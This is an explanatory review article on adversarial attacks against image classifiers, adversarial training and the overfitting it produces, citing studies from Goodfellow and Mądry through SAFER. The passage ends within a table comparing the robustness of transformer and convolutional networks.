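# Adversarial overfitting in transformer fine-tuning: layer selection and sharpness-aware minimisation as remedies

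## What are adversarial attacks, adversarial training and transformer fine-tuning?

Adversarial training makes machine learning models, most often image classifiers, resist inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. The model trains on similarly altered inputs, which a program keeps generating during training. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted it among the few defences that nobody had yet broken. However, it is slow, and the model loses some accuracy on ordinary images. It also often overfits, so the model resists attacks on its training images better than attacks on new ones. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, proposed reducing this overfitting in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models and many image models, by adjusting only a few layers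 late in training.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. The change was invisible to a person, but it made the classifier GoogLeNet give the photograph a different label.

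Robustness means little until someone fixes how much the attacker may change. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out, an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into plain grey. A threat model is the stated limit. For an image $x$ made of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, it is usually the set of images within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

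$$\{z \in [0,1]^d : \|z - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The subscript $p$ indicates how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ limit ("ell-infinity"), distance is the largest change to any single number, so the attacker may change every number in the image by up to $\epsilon$. Under the ℓ2 limit, distance is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For small images, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use the customary values of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so dividing by 255 converts the limits to a 0-to-1 scale, where 8/255 is about 0.03.

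A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. An attacker who changes every number by the full ℓ∞ limit moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change one number by half its full range, or change all of them by only about 2.3/255 each.

### How an attack finds the change

Training a network means computing the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) with respect to the weights, then moving the weights to lower it. An attack holds the weights still, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

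$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. Only the sign of the gradient matters, because the ℓ∞ limit allows each number to change by the full $\epsilon$ regardless of how much the others change.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

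$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The $\Pi$ is the projection. For ℓ∞, it clips each number to the nearest value that is within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. The search normally starts from a random point inside the limit. Gopal and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.03$, $\alpha = 0.007$ and 20 steps, which is why the attack is called "PGD-20". Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, use nearly the same values, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$.

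For example, suppose a classifier with two input features computes the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.58$, where a positive score means class A. An input of class A at (0.50, 0.40) scores 0.12, so the classifier is right. The attack uses $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, and starts from the input itself to keep the arithmetic simple.

With the usual logistic loss, the gradient at this input is about (−1.41, 0.94). Its signs are (−, +), so one PGD step moves the input to (0.48, 0.42). The score drops to 0.02 and the loss rises from 0.635 to 0.683, but the label is still A. A second step would reach (0.46, 0.44), which is 0.04 from the start in both features, so clipping brings it back to (0.47, 0.43), where the score is −0.03 and the classifier mislabels the input.

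FGSM would have reached the same point in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, it finds the worst change the limit allows. They also show that images are so vulnerable because they have many features, and the attack's effect grows with the number of features. If the weights have average size $m$ and there are $n$ features, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This is 0.15 in the example above, but about 230 with the same average weight and 3,072 features.

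Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the input moves, and several short steps usually do more damage than one long one. Mądry and colleagues trained a network adversarially and measured its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack. With the same perturbation limit for each attack, robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20. Reports of robust accuracy therefore need to state both the threat model and the attack.

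### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail, and then it makes a model look better than it is. Croce and Hein traced many such failures to the fixed step size and to the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient all but vanishes when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1 (one form of what researchers call gradient masking). Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune:

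- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adapts to the progress of the search.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which stays the same if someone rescales the model's outputs. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within the limit.
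- **Square Attack** uses random search and no gradients. It sees only the model's output scores, and gets 5,000 tries per image.

An image counts towards the model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy under the ensemble therefore can't exceed the lowest figure for any single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks succeed on different images. For one published defence, the four attacks left robust accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%, and the combined figure was 18.5%. Another defence kept 89.5% under APGD-CE but 0% under the targeted DLR attack. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

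### White-box and black-box attacks

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker without the weights can query the model and observe its outputs, as Square Attack does. The attacker can also build adversarial examples against a substitute model and try them on the real one, which is called a transfer attack. These examples often fool the real model too, because different networks tend to make the same mistakes.

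Transfer attacks are normally weaker than attacks with full access to the model. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD with full access. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was built on a copy trained only on clean images. Gopal and colleagues also used transfer for their black-box tests, attacking each model with examples made on another.

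### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises the loss on a given image. The defender's outer problem is to choose weights that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the worst-case loss were near zero on every image, no permitted attack could succeed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the method known as PGD-AT uses PGD to approximate the solution.

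One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Add random noise within the limit, then run $K$ steps of PGD against the model as it currently stands. Every step takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the network.
3. Feed in the finished adversarial images, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
4. Throw the adversarial images away. The weights have changed, so the next time these images come up they need a new attack.

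Adversarial training with a $K$-step attack needs $K + 1$ backward passes per weight update, where ordinary training needs one. That makes 8 for the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues trained with, and 21 for the 20-step attack in SAFER. Making the adversarial examples takes almost all the training time, so a method that makes the weight update somewhat slower or faster barely changes the total.

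Step 3 might not move the weights in a useful direction, since changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does when the functions are smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neural networks trained with PGD satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images the model gets right. Their larger network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

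### Transformers for images

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, which for text represent words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied the same design to images and called it the vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$, so a 32×32 image with patches of side 4 gives 64 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, a learned position vector marks where the patch was in the image, and an extra "class token" is added to the sequence. After the last block, a small final layer, called the head, predicts the label from the class token.

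In between sits a stack of identical blocks, each with its own weights. A block has two parts:

$$z' = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(z')) + z'$$

Attention moves information between patches. Three matrices compute a query, a key and a value for every patch, and the match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first receives. A fourth matrix, the output projection, mixes the result. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each patch separately, with one matrix that widens the vector and another that narrows it. "Norm" rescales the numbers to a steady range, and "+ z" adds the block's input to the result, so each part only computes a correction.

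The base-sized model, ViT-B, has 12 blocks and uses vectors with 768 entries, which the MLP widens to 3,072. Each block has about 2.4 million weights in its four attention matrices and about 4.7 million in its two MLP matrices. Together, the 12 blocks hold about 85 million of the model's 86 million weights. Each block contains several layers, and Gopal and colleagues treat attention, projection and MLP layers as different types when they choose which to train.

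Three ViT variants recur in this research. DeiT keeps the ViT design but changes the training so that the model can learn from less data, partly by imitating a teacher network. Swin computes attention inside small windows that shift from block to block, and merges patches as the network gets deeper. ConViT initialises some of its attention layers to imitate convolutions, the local filters used in older convolutional networks, and training can then move the layers away from this behaviour.

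### Pre-training, fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

Most people pre-train a large transformer once on a big general dataset, then fine-tune it for each task by continuing to train it on a smaller, task-specific dataset. Before fine-tuning a ViT, they replace its head with one that has the right number of classes for the new task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not make a model robust. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked a ViT-B during fine-tuning on the Caltech-256 photograph collection. Under a mild PGD attack of 1/255, robust accuracy rose to about 25% in the first 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to around 90%. Adversarial fine-tuning replaces the clean images with adversarial ones. In SAFER, "fine-tuning" has the narrower meaning of a later phase of adversarial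 training, after an earlier phase has trained all the layers.

Freezing means leaving chosen weights at their current values. Wang and colleagues write it as an update with a mask $m$, which is 1 for a trainable weight and 0 for a frozen one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, (m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Frozen layers still take part in every prediction, and PGD must still send gradients back through them to reach the pixels. Freezing therefore saves memory in adversarial training but little time.

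LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and only $B$ and $A$ are trained. For a 768×768 matrix and a rank (the narrow dimension) of 32, this means training 49,152 numbers instead of 589,824, a twelfth as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. Afterwards, $BA$ can be added into $W_0$ so that the finished model runs no slower. Every layer with a LoRA addition can change, but only in a limited number of directions.

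### The datasets

- **CIFAR-10** has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same size and split but 100 classes, which leaves a tenth as many training images per class.
- **ImageNet** has about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes; a bigger version, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million and often serves for pre-training.
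- **Imagenette** is a subset of ImageNet with only 10 classes, far cheaper to train on and far easier.

The ℓ∞ limit is usually 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, so robust accuracies on the two are not directly comparable.

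## What is adversarial overfitting, and why does it happen?

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. In ordinary image classification, overfitting does surprisingly little harm. Large networks can fit every training image and still get better on test images, so people tend to train them for as long as they can. In adversarial training, however, training past a certain point usually makes the model less robust to attacks on new images.

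Researchers use "overfitting" for at least three failures of adversarial training. They look different on a training curve, which plots accuracy after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

| Kind | Where the model fails | What the training curve shows |
|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | New images, under the attack used in training | Robust accuracy keeps rising on training images, but peaks and then declines on test images |
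| Catastrophic overfitting | Multi-step attacks, after training on a one-step attack | Accuracy under FGSM jumps, while accuracy under PGD drops to about zero within a few epochs |
| Overfitting to an attack type | A kind of change that was not in the training | Accuracy rises on the trained kind of change and stays flat on the other |

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting and showed how common it is. They ran PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and continued training two published ImageNet models. All the networks were convolutional. The attack took ten steps on the three smaller datasets.

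They measured robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The "best" figure below is the lowest error at any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and the "last" figure is the average error over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Limit | Best | Last | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
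| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because the error varied by about nine points across the last few epochs. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, clean test error instead fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

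The decline is closely tied to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error dropped sharply just after the first cut, reached its best value, and then rose until the end of training. On SVHN, where the rate started at 0.01, the error began to rise before any cut. A low learning rate therefore seems to trigger the decline, rather than the sudden change. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the rate gradually, which smoothed the error curve, but the models still overfitted and their best checkpoints were worse than those from the stepped schedule.

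The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. With early stopping, plain PGD-AT did as well as TRADES, a 2019 method that trains on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's predictions. The published robust test error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which people regarded as a substantial advance on PGD-AT. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD-AT, stopped early, and got 42.3% under the same 20-step attack. When they reran TRADES, the error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training, so its result also depended on stopping early. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms, though TRADES is the one they compared directly.

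Rice and colleagues chose these "best" checkpoints using the test set, which is a flaw, but the effect was small. When they instead used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18 (a fairly small convolutional network), robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set.

None of the standard remedies for overfitting did better on its own. With the same ResNet-18, two penalties on large weights ended at 53.0% and 55.2%. Cutout, which masks part of each image, ended at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 49.1%. Wider networks were more robust overall but still had a large gap between their best and last checkpoints.

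Extra data was the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. The error then varied so much between epochs that its final average was 47.1%, although the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. Early stopping only preserves the best checkpoint, whereas the extra images improved it. A new remedy for robust overfitting should therefore beat an early-stopped model, since one that has trained for too long is much easier to beat.

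### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting mostly occurs when people train with FGSM to save time. FGSM takes only one step to find an adversarial input, and a network can learn a loss surface on which that step reaches a point with low loss, while nearby points still have much higher loss. The network then has a low training loss but almost no real robustness.

*SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD falling to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. Clean accuracy stays high during the collapse, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). But running PGD on a batch of training images is enough to detect it. This check doesn't detect robust overfitting, because the model does resist the attack on its training images.

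Rice and colleagues also showed that robust test error can rise during FGSM training even without a collapse. Training with a step size of 10/255 eventually collapsed. A step size of 7/255 prevented this, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end.

Many methods can now prevent the collapse, including random starting points, adaptive step sizes, and extra penalties in the loss, but its cause is still debated. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response, because the network overfits to the one-step perturbation as if it were such a trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights. Robust overfitting is the more relevant problem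 for SAFER, which trains with 20-step PGD.

### Overfitting to one type of change

A model can also learn to handle one kind of change without getting any better at handling another. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, using a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches. They fine-tuned copies on 10,000 blurred ImageNet photographs, each copy at one of three blur strengths, and tested them on 1,000 new images.

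The original model classified 64.9% of the blurred test images correctly. Copies fine-tuned on blurred images reached 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%, and the one trained on the strongest blur did best. Their accuracy on images with random noise showed "minimal to no changes". Models fine-tuned on noise improved on noisy images but not on blurred ones. Accuracy on unaltered photographs barely changed in either case.

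Blur and random noise are ordinary corruptions, although Gao and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning. Nobody searched for the change to each image that would most increase the model's error, so we can't infer from the results how these models would perform under PGD. The overfitting was also mild, since the models got neither better nor worse on the other corruption.

Some of their measurements suggest why the gain was so narrow. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare how the model represented an image before and after blurring. The two representations were about as similar in the fine-tuned model as in the original, so fine-tuning seems to have changed how the network uses its features more than the features themselves.

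### Are one-hot labels to blame?

Robust overfitting is the hardest of the three to explain. A good explanation has to account for why test robustness falls instead of levelling off, why the decline starts once the learning rate is low, and why the problem depends on the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found severe overfitting at larger perturbation limits and a much weaker effect at 2/255.

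In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute adversarial overfitting to the training labels. These are usually one-hot, meaning that they assign a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to all the others. For some adversarial examples, a probability of 1 is too high. If a photograph of a cat already looks slightly like a dog, an attacker can make it so ambiguous that a good classifier should be unsure. To reach the one-hot target, the network has to memorise that image. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that this memorisation happens after the learning rate falls, and that it makes the network less robust on other examples.

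Networks certainly have the capacity for it. When Dong, Xu and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, a network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images. (PGD-AT failed to converge on random labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable.)

They had two pieces of evidence that memorisation causes the overfitting. First, the overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit was small, where confident labels are more reasonable. Second, the same images were hard for different networks. When they trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by adversarial loss, the rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

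They then tried temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each image and penalises new predictions that differ from it, so the model can remain unsure about hard images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of plain PGD-AT under ten-step PGD fell from 52.64% at the best checkpoint to 44.92% at the end of training. With temporal ensembling, it fell only from 55.79% to 54.83%. Final accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, also improved, from 41.84% to 49.62%.

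This supports the idea but doesn't quite prove it. Any theory that attributes overfitting to hard images would predict both pieces of evidence, and temporal ensembling changes the targets for every image, hard or easy. A comparison with label smoothing helps a little, because label smoothing lowers the target confidence equally for all images and still left a drop of 4.80 points. It seems to matter that the target depends on the image.

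### Small-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They noticed that most training examples have a small loss under weak attacks, where there is no robust overfitting, but that strong attacks produce a mixture of small and large losses. So they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and left out examples according to their loss.

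Leaving out large-loss examples from about epoch 100 onward did not prevent overfitting, but leaving out small-loss examples from the start of training did. Most of the overfitting came from examples whose losses were larger before the learning rate fell and small afterwards.

Yu and colleagues think that some adversarial examples become easy as the network grows more robust, and that continuing to fit them makes the model worse. They proposed raising the loss on these examples instead of discarding them. One version of their method does this by perturbing the weights, an idea close to the one behind sharpness-aware minimisation. Raising the loss prevented robust overfitting, but they don't really explain why fitting an easy adversarial example should harm robustness on other images.

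The two theories may partly describe the same images at different times. An image that the network memorises begins with a large loss and ends with a small one, as the most harmful examples did. Leaving out every small-loss example also stops the network from fitting any image too closely, so it would prevent memorisation whichever images were responsible.

The other experiment is harder to reconcile. If hard images cause the overfitting, leaving out the ones with the largest losses at epoch 100 should have helped. The images that later cause overfitting may have only moderate losses at that stage, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

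### Low-quality examples

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, removed hard images before training began, and got a clearer result. They scored each image by the share of epochs in which the model classified its adversarial version correctly:

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{number of epochs with a correct prediction under attack}}{\text{total number of epochs}}$$

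They called images with low scores "low-quality". The ranking was similar across random starting points, training methods and network architectures. Many of the lowest-scoring images look ambiguous, though inspection suggested that most are not simply mislabelled.

They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into halves by quality. Adversarial training on the high-quality half produced almost no robust overfitting, while training on the other half produced a lot. They also tried removing images in order of quality. Overfitting disappeared for PGD-AT after they removed about 30% of the images, and for TRADES after about 50%. Removing the same number of images at random did not have this effect, so the smaller dataset was not the reason.

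The removed images also contributed little to adversarial training. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, removing 40% of the training set lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy by less than a percentage point. The same images are valuable in ordinary training, where a model trained on the low-quality half had higher clean accuracy than one trained on the high-quality half.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Dong, Liu and Shang changed the data and the overfitting went away. But the quality score comes from adversarial training itself, so "low-quality" mostly means "hard to learn under attack". We can't tell from the score what makes an image hard to learn or why learning it should harm robustness, although they suggest that the network might forget useful features in the process.

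### Images a network can't learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, give the most detailed recent support for the idea that hard images cause adversarial overfitting. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starting points each. They took each model at its peak robust accuracy, before overfitting set in, and looked for training images that all 60 models got wrong under attack.

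ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images, about a tenth of the training set. MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, had 8,979, while the much larger WRN-28-10 had only 1,697. Larger networks can learn many of the images that smaller ones cannot, so whether an image is hard depends on the network as well as the dataset, not on the dataset alone as previously thought.

Lee and Chung then replaced learnable images with these "unlearnable" ones to build training sets in which the unlearnable share ranged from 0% to 20%. With PGD-AT, the gap between robust training and robust test accuracy grew as that share increased.

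They also offer a mechanism, which they prove for a simplified two-layer network. It works as follows.

1. The network learns the robust features it is able to represent. Its loss on the learnable images becomes small, so they stop having much effect on the weights.
2. The unlearnable images still have large losses. They depend on a feature that the network can't represent, so they keep pushing the weights.
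3. The only way left to reduce these losses is to memorise random details of the individual images.
4. An attacker can use the memorised details to override the good features, including on new images.

In this model, robust test error goes to zero if all the training images are learnable, but a small share of unlearnable images raises it to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. The theory explains why robustness declines after an initial success. However, Lee and Chung assume that the network can't detect the missing feature, and real networks are unlikely to divide images so neatly.

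Lee and Chung's distillation experiments connect this to the labels. In adversarial distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a robust "teacher" instead of one-hot labels. Lee and Chung compared two teachers by their entropy on the unlearnable images, which is 0 for certainty and about 2.3 for an even spread over ten classes. Students of the teacher with an entropy of 0.059 lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, compared with 0.53 points for students of the teacher with an entropy of 1.882. The pattern held for all five distillation methods they tried.

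The two teachers differ in other ways, but entropy also predicted student robustness across a larger collection of public models. So Dong, Xu and colleagues were probably right that overconfident targets are part of the problem, at least for images that the network can't learn robustly.

It is unclear how model size affects adversarial overfitting. WRN-28-10 has about a third as many unlearnable images as ResNet-18, but networks of these two sizes overfit by similar amounts. Rice and colleagues saw error rise by 8.2 points with a network of WRN-28-10's size, and Dong, Xu and colleagues saw accuracy fall by 7.7 points with ResNet-18. Perhaps a few unlearnable images are enough to cause overfitting, as in the theory, or perhaps a larger network memorises them more thoroughly.

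### Too little data

Another explanation is that robust learning needs more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem with two classes. Each example consists of $d$ numbers, and each number is a signal of about size 1, whose sign depends on the class, plus random noise. The noise is large, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

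A natural classifier flips the signs of the training examples in one class, then uses the average of all $n$ examples as its weights. On a new clean example, the signals add up to a score of about $d$ while the noise largely cancels out. One training example is enough to reduce the error to 1%.

An attacker who can change each number by $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight still contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker chooses the direction of every change, so this noise now adds up instead of cancelling. Leaving out constants, the classifier survives only if

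$$\frac{\epsilon d \sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d, \quad \text{which means} \quad n > \epsilon^2 \sigma^2 \propto \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

With a fixed $\epsilon$, robust learning needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better on this problem. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but real images differ too much from the model for this to be a prediction. The extra data requirement also depends on the type of data. In a second model, where every number is either +1 or −1, rounding the inputs removes the attack and therefore the need for extra data.

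Their experiments supported the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified nearly all the training images under attack, but on test images it had only 47% robust accuracy, compared with about 87% clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

This explains the large gap between training and test robustness, but not why test robustness gets worse during training, when the amount of data stays the same. Quantity also can't be the only factor, because Dong, Liu and Shang stopped the overfitting by removing 30% of the images.

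Still, later work has confirmed that more data helps a great deal if it is the right kind. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) argues that ordinary augmentation, such as cropping, has limited value because the new images stay close to the originals. Images from a generative model can cover parts of the distribution that the training set misses.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) took this much further in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They used a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to generate up to 50 million extra CIFAR-10 images. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With a large convolutional network, AutoAttack accuracy was 65.54% with one million generated images, 67.92% with five million and 70.69% with 50 million. The larger runs also trained for longer, so the extra data doesn't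 account for the whole increase. An earlier model with the same architecture and no generated data had reached 57.14%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues report that the generated images largely or entirely removed robust overfitting. In the run with 50 million generated images, each one came up less than twice on average, which left the network little opportunity to memorise it. Rare exposure to the original images doesn't explain the result, because each original came up about 400 times, twice as often as in the 200-epoch runs of Rice and colleagues.

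Adding training data has limits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling research in which CIFAR-10 robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. Poor generated images also reduce the benefit. A model trained on plenty of data can still be a bad teacher. In Lee and Chung's comparison, the low-entropy teacher had trained on 100 million generated images, but its students overfitted badly.

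### Activation functions

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla et al. (2021) studied the network's activation functions rather than the data. An activation function is a simple nonlinear function that the network applies to each number between layers. The common ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, which gives it a sharp corner, while SiLU is smoother. They argued that high-curvature activations let the output bend more sharply as the input changes, so smaller perturbations can fool the model.

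They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different activations. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20.

| Activation | Training, last | Test, last | Gap (points) | Early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT (high curvature) | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.06 | 50.31% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 | 51.06% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.14 | 50.15% |
| SiLU (low curvature) | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 | 49.41% |

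Switching from ReLU to SiLU reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7, but almost all of this came from lower training accuracy. Final test accuracy was slightly worse with SiLU, and a ReLU network with early stopping beat both. SiLU was more useful on CIFAR-100, where its final accuracy was 24.29% against 18.81% for ReLU, but ReLU reached 25.91% with early stopping.

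Another of their experiments, which used a version of SiLU with adjustable curvature, is even stronger evidence against the idea that a large gap is harmful in itself. Raising the curvature from the lowest setting to the highest widened the gap from 1.76 to 38.57 points, but test accuracy also rose from 45.24% to 50.63%. Low-curvature activations appear to limit how closely the network can fit the training set, which prevents some useful learning as well as some overfitting.

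Dong, Xu and colleagues also found that curvature with respect to the input poorly predicted the gap between training and test robustness. Of the four measures they compared, the flatness of the loss around the trained weights was the most reliable predictor. Sharpness-aware minimisation tries to increase this flatness.

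## Are transformers especially prone to it, and does pre-training help?

Most of the experiments described so far used convolutional networks. Gopal and colleagues base SAFER on the premise that vision transformers are "particularly prone to adversarial overfitting" because they have so many parameters and a complex architecture. They cite no experiment that compares transformers with convolutional networks, and the evidence from other research is weak. Some large transformers overfit badly when they train on a one-step attack. But with matched training, several transformers have overfitted less than convolutional networks to the type of attack used in training, and a transformer trained from scratch may fit the training data too poorly to overfit.

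### Comparisons with convolutional networks

A direct test would train both kinds of network in the same way and compare how far robust accuracy falls between the best checkpoint and the last. Such a test is hard to find, but Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs, but mainly measured overfitting to the type of attack used in training. They trained every model on ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255, then also tested it on ℓ2 attacks and on ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven of the networks. In the last column, an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

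| Network | Kind | ℓ∞ (PGD) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 46.48% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| ViT | Transformer | 46.02% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| Swin | Transformer | 48.61% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| CvT | Transformer with convolutions | 41.36% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |
| VGG | Convolutional | 50.87% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| WideResNet | Convolutional | 55.17% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
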